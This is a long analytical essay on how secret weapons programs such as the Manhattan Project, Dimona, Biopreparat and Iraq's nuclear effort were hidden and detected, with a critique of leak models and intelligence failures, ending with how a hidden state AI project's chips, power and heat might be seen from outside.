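Albright was more cautious about the separators. He thought Tarmiya could have made its first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in 1992 at the earliest if Iraq fed it slightly enriched uranium, or in 1993 if it used natural uranium. Iraq had tried to get enriched feed abroad and failed.

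Even 1993 may be too early. At full capacity, with 70 separators running 55 percent of the time, Tarmiya could have made 15 to 30 kilograms a year. Iraq had installed only eight, and one of them was running only 15 to 25 percent of the time. Workers had been adding about one a month since January 1990, and at that pace they would not have installed the last until late 1995 or early 1996. They might have sped up, since 17 were being assembled at once.

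The answer also depends on what counts as a bomb. The design Iraq was close to finishing was about 120 centimeters in diameter. A warhead that fit its Al Hussein missile, at 70 to 80 centimeters, would have taken significantly longer to develop. Reiter lists other unsolved problems with the explosive lenses and the neutron source, and argues that these alone would have kept Iraq from having a weapon by 1991.

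### How the IAEA changed its safeguards

Iraq nearly built a bomb while the IAEA was inspecting it, and this convinced governments to make safeguards much stronger, according to Baker (2023), who studied the history for lessons on inspecting data centers in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. One change is that inspectors now accept tips from national intelligence services, compare them with their own information and follow up on suspicious sites.

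They also began to use environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in any uranium particles on the cloth. Enrichment plants release tiny amounts of their product, which are very hard to clean up completely, so one particle can contradict a state's declaration. The hostages' clothing had been an accidental sample of this kind. In 1967, Israel had refused to let American visitors wipe surfaces at Dimona. Sampling can reveal a hidden process, but inspectors still have to get close to the right building.

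The Additional Protocol of 1997 made it easier for inspectors to look for undeclared plants. States that accept it must declare more, including some non-nuclear buildings next to nuclear ones, and must let inspectors visit places with no declared nuclear material. Inspectors already at a site like Tuwaitha can ask to enter any building there, sometimes with only two hours' notice. Away from declared sites, they usually need a specific question to resolve, so the protocol does not let them search a country freely.

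In Baker's comparison of old and new systems, the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though in every case the weapons program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Iraq fits this description only because it lost a war. The strongest systems, including safeguards under the Additional Protocol, had no known major failures and caught every known attempt at a serious violation.

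This is encouraging, but there were at most a few such attempts, and the record cannot include violations that nobody has discovered. States can also avoid the stronger system, as Iran did when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. After Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify how much highly enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Iran's case does not contradict Baker's finding, because Iran withdrew access openly instead of deceiving inspectors who had it, but it shows that the protocol only works while a government lets inspectors use it.

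### The detection dates

Iraq formally decided to enrich uranium in late 1981, which is the fairest starting date for measuring how long detection took. The first signal is harder to date. *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer and Hurni, 1995) discusses the 1979 discovery at CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva, that Iraq was interested in calutrons. That was two years before the formal decision, and it is not clear that any intelligence service took notice. The signs of centrifuge work that reached Western governments in the late 1980s are a safer choice for the first signal.

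The separation plants were recognized in June and July 1991, after a detection lag of about nine and a half years. That was more than three times the lag for the reactor at Dimona and about half the lag for Biopreparat. Inspectors obtained proof of the bomb design in September 1991. The crash program began in August 1990 and stayed secret until August 1995, even though inspectors were working in Iraq for most of that time.

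## Whether size and time give a secret away

People often claim that nothing the size of the Manhattan Project could stay secret, because too many people would know about it for too long. The four programs allow a rough test, but some of the figures are poor, and the least reliable is the number of people who knew what each program was for.

*Life* magazine guessed in a 1945 article, quoted in PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, that perhaps a thousand people knew the Manhattan Project involved atoms, and that no more than a few dozen in the country knew its "full meaning". A few dozen is surely too low, since the scientists at Los Alamos knew they were designing a bomb. A thousand is a more reasonable working figure, but it may be low too.

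Issues in Science and Technology reports Alibek's figures, which put about 70,000 people in the whole Soviet program and about 40,000 of them in Biopreparat, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers. The Federation of American Scientists gives only 25,000 to 32,000 for the whole program. Alibek was in a good position to know, and his total is close to the 65,000 in Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, though the two figures may share sources. The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. Scientists in the secret laboratories therefore generally knew that they were working on weapons, even if some did not know that a treaty banned them.

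| | Manhattan Project | Dimona | Biopreparat | Iraq before 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak staff | 125,310 | No reliable figure | About 40,000 | Up to 27,000 |
| Knew the purpose | Perhaps 1,000 | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps most of 9,000 scientists and engineers | Unknown |
| Cost at the time | About $2 billion | $40–200 million (American guess in 1960) | Unknown; billions of rubles for the whole Soviet program | $5–12 billion |
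| Main sites | 3 | 1 | About 40, a dozen of them major | 16 |
| Start of work | 1942 | Early 1958 | End of 1971 | Late 1981 |
| First signal | Soviet Union: 1941 | April 1958 | None on record before 1989; the 1979 outbreak pointed to the military | Late 1980s |
| Recognition | Soviet Union: 1942–43. Germany and Japan: not before Hiroshima | 8 December 1960 | Late 1989 to May 1990 | June–July 1991 |
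| Detection lag | Soviet Union: at most about 1.5 years | A little under 3 years | About 18 years | About 9.5 years |
| What settled the matter | Spies | Photographs and a visiting professor | A defector | Inspectors, after a war |

The claim that size and time give a secret away is false as stated. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Germany and Japan for three years, while the Soviet Union recognized it within about a year and a half. The project was the same size for all three rivals, so size cannot explain the difference. Dimona was probably the smallest of the four projects, yet the United States recognized it much sooner than it recognized Biopreparat or the Iraqi program.

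The four cases in the table are too few to measure how much size matters, and none provides the most relevant test, a project with more than 100,000 staff in an open society in peacetime. The Manhattan Project was huge, but it was hidden inside a war economy. Wellerstein estimates that it employed about 0.2 percent of the American labor force at its peak. Biopreparat was large and operated mostly in peacetime, but in a closed state. Dimona was in a democracy that was formally at peace with its main rival for information, the United States, but it was small. A project that combined all three conditions might be considerably harder to hide than any of these.

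### Which parts of the secret size exposed

The projects' size mostly exposed their existence and location. By the end of the war Oak Ridge had 75,000 residents and Hanford 50,000, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*. The government could leave the towns off the map, but it could not hide them from the neighbors or from the roughly one in 250 Americans who had worked on the project. The United States had listed Iraq's Tarmiya plant in its catalog of installations before it knew what the plant did, and Biopreparat's institutes operated openly.

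Size revealed a site's purpose only when some part of the site was too big for its cover story, as with the power lines at Dimona and the transformers at Tarmiya. Biopreparat's large fermenters did not reveal its purpose because they fit its cover as a drug industry.

Large spending was also poor evidence of a project's purpose. The Manhattan Project spent $111 million in August 1944, its most expensive month, and most members of Congress still did not know what the money was for. According to Cohen and Burr, when the American secretary of state asked his French counterpart in December 1960 how Israel had paid for Dimona, the French minister said he assumed the money came from the United States. American officials then worried that Israel had diverted aid and tax-deductible donations to the reactor.

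It is even harder to judge a project's progress from its size. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet bomb project used about 600,000 people, roughly as many as the Manhattan Project hired. American analysts knew that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, but the test of August 1949 came sooner than they expected.

Rivals had more chances to discover a program the longer it ran, but those chances came mostly from a few large events. An accident at Sverdlovsk, a defection in 1989 and the Gulf War did far more to expose the Soviet and Iraqi programs than small, steady leaks did.

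### Grimes's leak model

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the claim treats exposure as just such a steady trickle. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have come out long ago. He assumed that every participant has the same small chance of giving the secret away each year, by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak is enough to expose it. If the number of participants stays constant, the formula is:

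**L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])**

- **L** is the probability that an insider has exposed the secret within t years.
- **t** is the number of years since the secret began.
- **N** is the number of people who share it.
- **p** is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year.
- **e** is the mathematical constant 2.718.

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a year. Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks per year. He applies the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate. Under that distribution, the chance of no leak in t years is e^(−rate × t), and L, the chance of at least one leak, is one minus that.

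To estimate p, Grimes took three American secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did:

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
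| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

He used the lowest value, about four in a million, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that value, at most 1,257 people can share a secret for ten years with less than a 5 percent chance of exposure. For a century, the limit is 125 people.

### The model applied to two programs

The Manhattan Project lasted about three years, from August 1942 to August 1945. If we count all 125,310 people on the payroll at its peak, the chance that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − 0.00000409)^125,310, or about 0.60. The rate is therefore 0.40 leaks a year, or 1.20 over three years, and L, the chance of at least one leak in that time, is 1 − e^(−1.20), or about 70 percent. If we count only the thousand people who knew that the work involved atoms, the rate falls to about 0.004 a year and L to 1.2 percent.

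The model therefore predicts either that the secret would probably come out or that it almost certainly would not, depending on whom one counts. Neither prediction fully matches what happened. The public did not learn the secret before Hiroshima, as the model predicts with the smaller count. But at least four people at Los Alamos, Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, spied for the Soviet Union. If a thousand people shared the secret for three years, that is one spy for every 750 person-years, a rate more than 300 times Grimes's value of p.

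The 1973 decree that Zilinskas describes is a fair starting date for Biopreparat, since few people could have leaked before the new institutes existed. Pasechnik defected sixteen years later. With all 40,000 staff, the model gives a 91 percent chance of exposure by then, and the chance passes 50 percent in less than five years. With only the 9,000 scientists and engineers, the chance by then is 44 percent, and it reaches 50 percent after about nineteen years.

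The smaller staff count fits the real date quite well, but this only weakly supports the model, because one event can fit a wide range of rates and both counts come from one man's recollection.

### Objections to the model

The biggest problem is that Grimes estimated p by counting the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, while conceding that far fewer would have known about PRISM. If 300 did, p would be a hundred times higher, and the chance of exposure for the thousand people who knew the Manhattan Project's secret would be about 63 percent instead of 1.2 percent. The calculation that uses the project's entire staff at least counts people the way Grimes did when he estimated p.

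Overcounting was sensible for his purpose. It makes p too low, which strengthens his argument if a faked moon landing still looks impossible. But it also makes secrets look safer than they are, which would mislead someone asking whether a government could hide a weapons program.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. All three secrets came out, and their participants were probably more likely to leak than people involved in secrets that were kept. Grimes acknowledges that this might make p too high, but thinks his other cautious choices outweigh it. Nobody can check that without knowing about the secrets that were kept. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also objects that three examples with guessed staff numbers are far too few. Grimes's highest estimate of p is about 60 times his lowest.

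The assumption that people leak independently does not fit the atomic spies well. Greenglass's brother-in-law recruited him, and Seborer belonged to the same spy group as two of his brothers. A shared cause can also keep everyone quiet, as the war did in the United States, or lead many people to talk at once, as the Soviet collapse did in the early 1990s. When leaks come in clusters, long periods without any are more likely for the same average number of leaks, so the formula would overstate the chance of early exposure even if p were right on average.

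A single leak is also often not enough to expose a secret project. The Manhattan Project survived more than 1,500 recorded leaks. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the head of the Soviet armed forces, said in a speech that his country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteriological weapons if its enemies did so first. Western newspapers reported the speech, but Western intelligence agencies still knew very little about the Soviet biological program at the time, according to Zilinskas. The important quantity is therefore the chance that someone who matters will believe a leak and follow it up, which the model leaves out.

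Grimes was also modeling how insiders expose a secret to the public, whereas a state with a secret weapons program worries mainly about its rivals. Discovery by rivals and exposure to the public can be decades apart. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project years before the American public did, and Britain and the United States kept quiet about Pasechnik for more than three years after he defected. Rivals can also find a project without an insider's help. Photographs did much to expose Dimona, and Grimes's formula doesn't account for such evidence.

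### The mathematical errors

Critics found an error in the published formula within days. Grimes had also modeled secrets whose participants gradually die, but he put the shrinking number of people into an equation that holds only when the number is constant. In his graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out rose and then fell, which is impossible. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader comment, compared this to dead patients coming back to life if one waits long enough.

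*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the single rate with one summed over time, so that each year counts only the people still alive. The correction did not change results for a constant number of participants, so the error does not affect the calculations for the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat. For a one-off event whose participants are 40 on average, the corrected model gives a more than 5 percent chance of exposure within ten years if about 1,328 people take part. Grimes used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

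The correction left another flaw in place. The part of the formula in square brackets is a probability, so it can never exceed 1, but Grimes uses it as an average number of leaks per year. Under his formula, even a secret shared by a million people would leak less than once a year on average, and no secret of any size could reach a 95 percent chance of exposure in under three years. This explains why his largest imaginary plots, with hundreds of thousands of participants, all fail after three to four years. Adding up each person's risk separately raises the Manhattan Project figure for all staff from 70 to about 79 percent, but makes almost no difference for a secret shared by a thousand people.

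Even without these errors, the formula's results would mostly reflect its assumptions. It supports the view that a secret is safer with fewer participants and less time, but its percentages should not be used to judge a real program.

### The programs missing from the sample

A secret program can enter a list of cases only after someone has discovered it, so every program on any such list, including this list of four, eventually came out. Better mathematics would not solve this selection problem.

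Suppose states started eight large secret programs, and rivals discovered four of them after 2, 3, 10 and 18 years but never discovered the others. A historian would know of only four programs, all exposed, after an average of about eight years. The true chance of discovery would be one half, but the historian's data would not show it. Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They can record that those patients survived at least that long, but a historian cannot record how long an unknown program has stayed secret.

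Secrets that came out for reasons unrelated to rivals' efforts to find them provide partial evidence. Iraq's crash program of 1990 might have stayed hidden well beyond 1995 if Saddam's son-in-law had not defected. Israel's plan to explode a nuclear device in 1967 stayed secret for fifty years. Seborer's spying became public almost seventy-five years after he arrived at Los Alamos. Some secrets can therefore last for decades, but these three were small compared with the programs they belonged to. No one has found a program with tens of thousands of staff that stayed completely hidden for that long. This is some evidence that such programs are rare, since old archives and former employees would probably have revealed at least one, but it is weak evidence about programs that began recently.

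### A simulation of concealment and detection

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, ask what would happen to future secret nuclear programs if new technology made them easier to hide more quickly than it made them easier to find. In their account, artificial intelligence could replace some of the skilled people a weapons program needs, and 3D printing could replace some of its suspicious purchases.

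Their model gives concealment and detection a score each. The difference between the two, concealment minus detection, determines the chance that other countries notice a secret program. Almost everything in it is an assumption:

- Concealment starts at 20 points and detection at 50.
- Concealment grows along an S-shaped curve to a ceiling of 120. Early on it doubles every three years, every two years or every seven months, depending on the scenario.
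- Detection improves in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In a "moonshot" version with heavy investment, it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and also responds more sharply to the gap.
- The chance of detection is 55 percent when the scores are equal, and never falls below 10 percent.
- States attempt a secret program at a rate of 0.05 a year worldwide, or one every twenty years. In some versions the rate rises up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead.

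The model then derives the chance that at least one program goes undetected over ten years:

| Early doubling time of concealment | Ordinary detection | Moonshot detection | Ordinary, with extra attempts | Moonshot, with extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| About 2 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well unless concealment improves very quickly, in which case governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. They present the model as a way to organize thinking, not as a forecast.

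That caution is necessary because simple arithmetic reproduces the most alarming row. With a seven-month doubling time, concealment overtakes detection after about thirteen months, and the chance of detection soon drops to its 10 percent minimum. Over the nearly nine years that remain, 0.05 attempts a year with a 90 percent chance of escape give 0.4 undetected programs, which corresponds to the 33 percent in the table. The moonshot barely helps because detection ends at 82 points while concealment can reach 120, so a lower ceiling for concealment would have produced a different conclusion.

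The growth rates are the weakest assumption. The seven-month figure comes from the pace at which some AI capabilities have been doubling, but a model that is twice as good at mathematics or programming does not make a reactor half as visible, because the reactor still needs uranium and gives off heat. Allison and Herzog include a ceiling to account for such physical limits, but no evidence ties the ceiling or the growth rates to any real program.

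To check their estimate of 0.05 attempts a year, Allison and Herzog count four secret nuclear efforts discovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives about 0.06 a year. But this is a rate of discoveries, and it equals the rate of attempts only if other countries found every program. The model initially assumes nearly this, since a 30-point lead for detection makes the chance of noticing a program more than 99.99 percent. The long delays in discovering programs in Iraq and the Soviet Union are a reason to doubt that detection was ever so reliable, though nuclear inspections have improved since then.

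The article also overstates the value of one remedy. It says raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. By its own formula, once concealment is far ahead, this change would lower the chance of escape only from 90 to 85 percent and the expected number of undetected programs by about 6 percent.

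## Why analysts missed some projects and imagined others

A rival can fail to stop a secret project at any of four points:

- nobody collects the evidence;
- somebody collects it but does not share it with the people who need it;
- analysts see it but misread it;
- analysts understand it, but their leaders do not act.

Germany missed the Manhattan Project mainly because it had no reliable agents in the United States and so collected almost nothing. The post-mortem on Dimona found that American offices had good evidence from 1958 but did not share it properly. Western services had no evidence of what Biopreparat's institutes were doing until Pasechnik brought it to them in 1989. In Iraq, American analysts had photographs of Tarmiya and a report that it might be nuclear, but they misread both.

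Leaders' inaction did not delay recognition in any of the four cases, because leaders can ignore a conclusion only after analysts have reached it. But it helped two of the programs continue. Washington accepted restricted visits to Dimona through the 1960s, and for more than a year Western leaders protested about Biopreparat only in private.

### Signals, noise and expectations

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of unshared and unnoticed evidence. She argued that American officials had many signals of the coming Japanese attack, but they were mixed with much more irrelevant or contradictory information, which she called noise. The signals look obvious in hindsight because the reader already knows which ones mattered.

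Her account fits Dimona well. The Norwegian heavy water sale was a strong signal, but the officials who read about it were also hearing about the harmless reactor at Soreq. Her account explains much less about Biopreparat, because the West had few signals about the civilian institutes. It doesn't explain the German failure, because few of the American leaks reached Berlin.

The political scientist Richard Betts was more pessimistic. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgment is uncertain, and reforms decay. He blamed most major failures on leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. The later history of Dimona supports him. The January 1961 post-mortem recommended that agencies collect more information and share more of it with each other, yet American estimates that year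 dropped the correct report of a separation plant.

But if failure is always likely, Betts's argument can't explain why the United States took less than three years to recognize the reactor at Dimona but more than fifteen to recognize Biopreparat. Explaining the difference requires knowing what evidence was available in each case.

Robert Jervis, who studied perception in international politics and advised the CIA, argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that expectations strongly influence what people see in evidence. Photo interpreters expected a nuclear plant to have its own fence and power lines, so they ruled out Tarmiya. Heisenberg could not imagine that the Americans had already built a bomb, so he discounted the report that they had.

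Jervis doesn't think analysts can avoid this. Nobody can interpret a photograph without some beliefs about the world, many correct conclusions depend on strong assumptions, and it is hard to know in advance which assumption needs checking. He also warns that studying only failures cannot show what causes them, since the same habits may be present in successes.

The Soviet discovery of the Allied bomb project suggests a limit to his argument, since expectations probably matter most when the evidence is thin. Beria suspected that the first reports were a trick, but documents from several well-placed spies gradually overcame much of his distrust. Expectations also can't replace evidence. British analysts firmly expected to find a large Soviet biological program in the late 1980s, but still needed Pasechnik to tell them what Biopreparat was.

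### The first Soviet bomb

On 24 August 1949 a CIA report repeated the agency's forecast that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one five days later. American analysts already knew that the project existed but misjudged its progress.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that analysts' forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate with further study. In October 1946 they estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it could have one before 1953.

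Analysts judged the Soviet atomic bomb project mainly by its access to uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the rest. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* puts their share at 97 percent of the world's known supply. Analysts therefore thought a shortage of ore would hold the project back, whatever Soviet scientists had learned from spies or captured Germans. But by 1946 the Soviet Union was already mining poorer but usable deposits in the Urals.

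The CIA had a good clue that the surveys were wrong. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported the engineer's figures, and that summer a source there supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for a Soviet uranium factory.

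That much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In a June 1947 summary report, analysts recognized that this amount pointed to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. They then dismissed the idea because they believed the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide available and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve.

Even on these figures, a shortage of ore was a poor reason to expect a late first Soviet bomb, though it was a reason to expect a small arsenal. At 60 tons a month, those supplies would have lasted more than three years, and reactors of that size could make 8 kilograms of plutonium in a little over two weeks at full power.

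Steury gives several explanations for the mistake. One former CIA scientist blamed hubris. Most of the analysts were physicists and engineers, who may have trusted geological data more than an informant. The office responsible also wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. The first two explanations are versions of Jervis's argument, and the calcium evidence supports them, since analysts understood what it implied before rejecting it.

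People with more access to secrets also tended to make worse forecasts. In November 1945 General Groves told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz publicly estimated in 1946 that it would take five. Groves knew how thoroughly his government had cornered the uranium market and how hard the industrial work had been. Gordin thinks Groves was right that uranium supply and industrial work would slow the Soviet Union most, but did not allow for Stalin's ability to force a ruined economy to serve one project.

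Gordin also notes that the date predicted by the popular five-year forecast kept moving. In 1945 it was 1950, and by 1948 it was 1953. Forecasters often did not say whether they meant five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, so they could agree on the number and still disagree about almost everything else.

American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles, but Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, at first refused to believe the result. Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that a few weeks later the CIA's director said, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." Yet the earliest date the agency had thought possible for a Soviet bomb was most of a year after the actual test.

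### The German bomb that did not exist

During the Second World War, American officials had made the opposite mistake. German scientists had led the early research on fission, and Germany had captured important laboratories in the countries it occupied. Many American scientists, close to panic at the thought of a German lead, persuaded their government to start looking for a German project in the summer of 1942. That June, German leaders had heard Heisenberg's doubts and decided against an industrial program. The Manhattan Project therefore spent nearly all of its money after its main rival had stopped competing.

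American officials received evidence that Germany had no such program, but Groves and others explained it away, as Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues discuss in *Book Review Roundtable*. German scientists were still publishing on subjects that the United States censored, which suggested that their government did not consider the work secret. The Americans decided that Germany was publishing the papers to mislead them. They would not infer from the continued publication that Germany had no project, although Flerov had correctly inferred an American one from missing papers. They also gave little weight to British codebreakers, who had read thousands of German messages without finding any sign of a bomb.

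Groves's investigators were convinced that Germany was not close to a bomb only in November 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers following the Allied armies, found documents in Strasbourg. Even then some suspicion remained. The next month Moe Berg, an American spy and former baseball player, took a pistol to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. He was to kill Heisenberg if he judged that Germany was close to a bomb, and he concluded that it was not.

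The belief that Germany was close to building an atomic bomb has persisted despite the evidence against it. In a 2005 article in the CIA's journal, Steury says in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building one when the Americans captured him.

Vince Houghton, whose book the reviewers were discussing, argues that the United States succeeded against Germany and failed against the Soviet Union because Groves controlled all atomic intelligence during the war and nobody did afterwards. The reviewers are not persuaded and offer a simpler explanation, that Allied troops could enter German laboratories and question the scientists, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. A stronger central office in 1949 would also have had few better estimates to choose from, since nearly everyone in government shared the same wrong assumptions. Some outside scientists were more worried, but officials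 had largely stopped listening to them, partly because those scientists favored international control of atomic energy.

Joshua Rovner, one of the reviewers, thinks the wartime mistake was reasonable. The Allies were already committed to destroying the Nazi government, so a false alarm would do little harm, while a missed German bomb could have been catastrophic. This is a persuasive defense of the search for a German bomb, but he understates the consequences of the error. Fear of Germany was also the main reason for building the American bomb, and that work continued at full speed after Strasbourg.

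### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no active programs.

A common explanation is that analysts overcorrected for earlier mistakes. They had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the Gulf War, and inspectors had then missed the crash program until 1995. After these two surprises, analysts could easily treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. The sequence of events fits this explanation, but overcorrection is hard to distinguish from sensible learning. Iraq really had hidden a huge program from inspectors, and it would have been careless for analysts to ignore that.

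Jervis traces the mistake to analysts' assumption that Saddam Hussein's policy had not changed. Saddam had apparently realized in the 1990s that he could not build large weapons programs under sanctions and inspections, but his refusal to cooperate fully with inspectors seemed to confirm that he was hiding weapons. David Kay, who led the search for weapons after the invasion, said that change is one of the hardest things for intelligence to detect, because people expect consistent behavior to continue.

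The assumption also made weak reports look stronger. An Iraqi source known as Curveball falsely described mobile biological laboratories, and his account led analysts working on chemical weapons to raise their estimates. Jervis defends the general practice of combining doubtful reports, since several can together make a good case if each has some chance of being true. The practice works much less well when analysts believe all the reports for the same reason.

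Jervis thinks political pressure from the Bush administration, which many people blame, encouraged too much certainty but did not cause the main error. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programs. The American agencies also resisted strong pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, which they could hardly have done if they were simply telling the White House what it wanted to hear. Jervis concludes that better analysis of the same evidence would have produced a less confident estimate, not the opposite one.

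### How often American estimates were wrong

Famous mistakes are a poor guide to how often analysts overestimate or underestimate secret projects. Montgomery and Mount examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons in their 2006 conference paper, *Misunderestimation*. They found that the United States overestimated programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. They attributed the errors mainly to policy-related causes, and less to culture and the way agencies work.

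Bollfrass reports nearly the opposite in Good Authority. He compared Cold War estimates by American, British, West German and East German intelligence, and calculated that the American and British ones were correct well over 90 percent of the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

The two studies count different things, but the period they cover may also matter. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, studied nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives success rates from which one can work out the number of each kind of error:

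| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable assessments | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 21 | 135 |
| Wrongly predicted that a state would seek the bomb | 18 | 8 |
| Wrongly predicted that it would not | 4 | 13 |

Most of the analysts' errors were false alarms in the late 1950s and misses in the 1960s. Someone who always predicted that a state would not seek the bomb would have been right 25 times out of 43 in the earlier period, slightly more often than the analysts were. The same prediction would have been right 64 percent of the time in the later period, when the analysts were right 87 percent of the time.

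Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures, which is some evidence against Betts's pessimism. Assessments of Israel were an exception and became less accurate after 1958. All these scores may be too high, because a prediction that a state would not seek the bomb counts as correct if the state hid its program and nobody has ever found it.

Bollfrass also found that analysts judged large, complex programs less accurately than small ones, and that programs with many imports were harder to judge.

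### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

Analysts rarely have proof, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm. Suppose an agency is watching 100 suspicious sites, and 10 of them belong to real weapons programs. The real sites tend to look more suspicious, but some innocent ones look bad too. Invented but plausible results for three thresholds might be:

| Evidence needed for an alarm | Real sites found | Real sites missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
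|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 18 | 31% |
| Weak | 9 | 1 | 45 | 17% |

If an agency accepts moderate evidence instead of requiring strong evidence, it finds three more real sites and raises 16 more false alarms, or about five for each additional site. If it also accepts weak evidence, it finds only one more site and raises another 27 false alarms. The right threshold therefore depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the agency should accept moderate evidence but not weak evidence.

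During the war against Germany, missing a real project could have been hundreds of times worse than raising a false alarm, so even weak evidence deserved attention. In 2003 a false alarm helped to justify the invasion of Iraq, and the standard of evidence that had made sense in 1943 was far too low.

American analysts studying Soviet forces in the Cold War often leaned toward the worst plausible case. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the country to buy more defense than it needed. The history also criticizes them for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans were partly a reaction to American actions. A false alarm can therefore help create the threat it warns about. Soviet officials likewise justified their own biological weapons program by citing an American one that no longer existed.

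Better evidence can reduce both missed projects and false alarms, while changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. If inspectors could visit all 26 sites flagged by moderate evidence and clear 15 of the 18 innocent ones, the agency would still find eight real sites, with only three false alarms. Bollfrass found that intelligence tended to be more accurate where international inspections were stricter.

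Analysts also have to be willing to change their minds when inspectors find nothing. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no banned weapons, including at a supposed biological weapons plant, but American and British agencies did not reassess. Jervis suspects that by then analysts knew their governments were committed to war and would not welcome a different conclusion. He considers the failure to reassess perhaps the best evidence that politics affected the intelligence.

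## What a hidden AI project would show from outside

A state building advanced AI in secret would need specialized chips, electricity, cooling equipment, and buildings. Rivals can see or count all four, and each has a rough counterpart in the nuclear programs. Chips are the scarce input, as uranium was. Heavy power lines helped reveal Dimona, and a large computing site needs them too. Reactors and data centers both must shed a lot of heat and need conspicuous buildings.

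A nuclear weapons program can shut its plants once it has enough plutonium, which keeps for thousands of years. An AI project has to keep its chips running for as long as it trains or uses its models, which gives rivals more time to notice it. But a data center releases nothing as revealing as krypton-85 or particles of enriched uranium. It gives off much the same heat and water vapor whatever its computers are working on.

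### The footprint of 100,000 chips

Analysts often measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, or multiples of what one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can do. A standard server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can draw up to about 130 megawatts, not counting the power needed to cool the building.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. The cluster would give off about five times as much heat as the Dimona reactor, whose power Israel gave as 26 megawatts. The Office of Technology Assessment thought infrared sensors should easily detect a reactor with about a third of the cluster's heat output. A data center spreads its heat over a wider area, so the same sensors might detect it less easily, but its cooling equipment would be visible in ordinary photographs.

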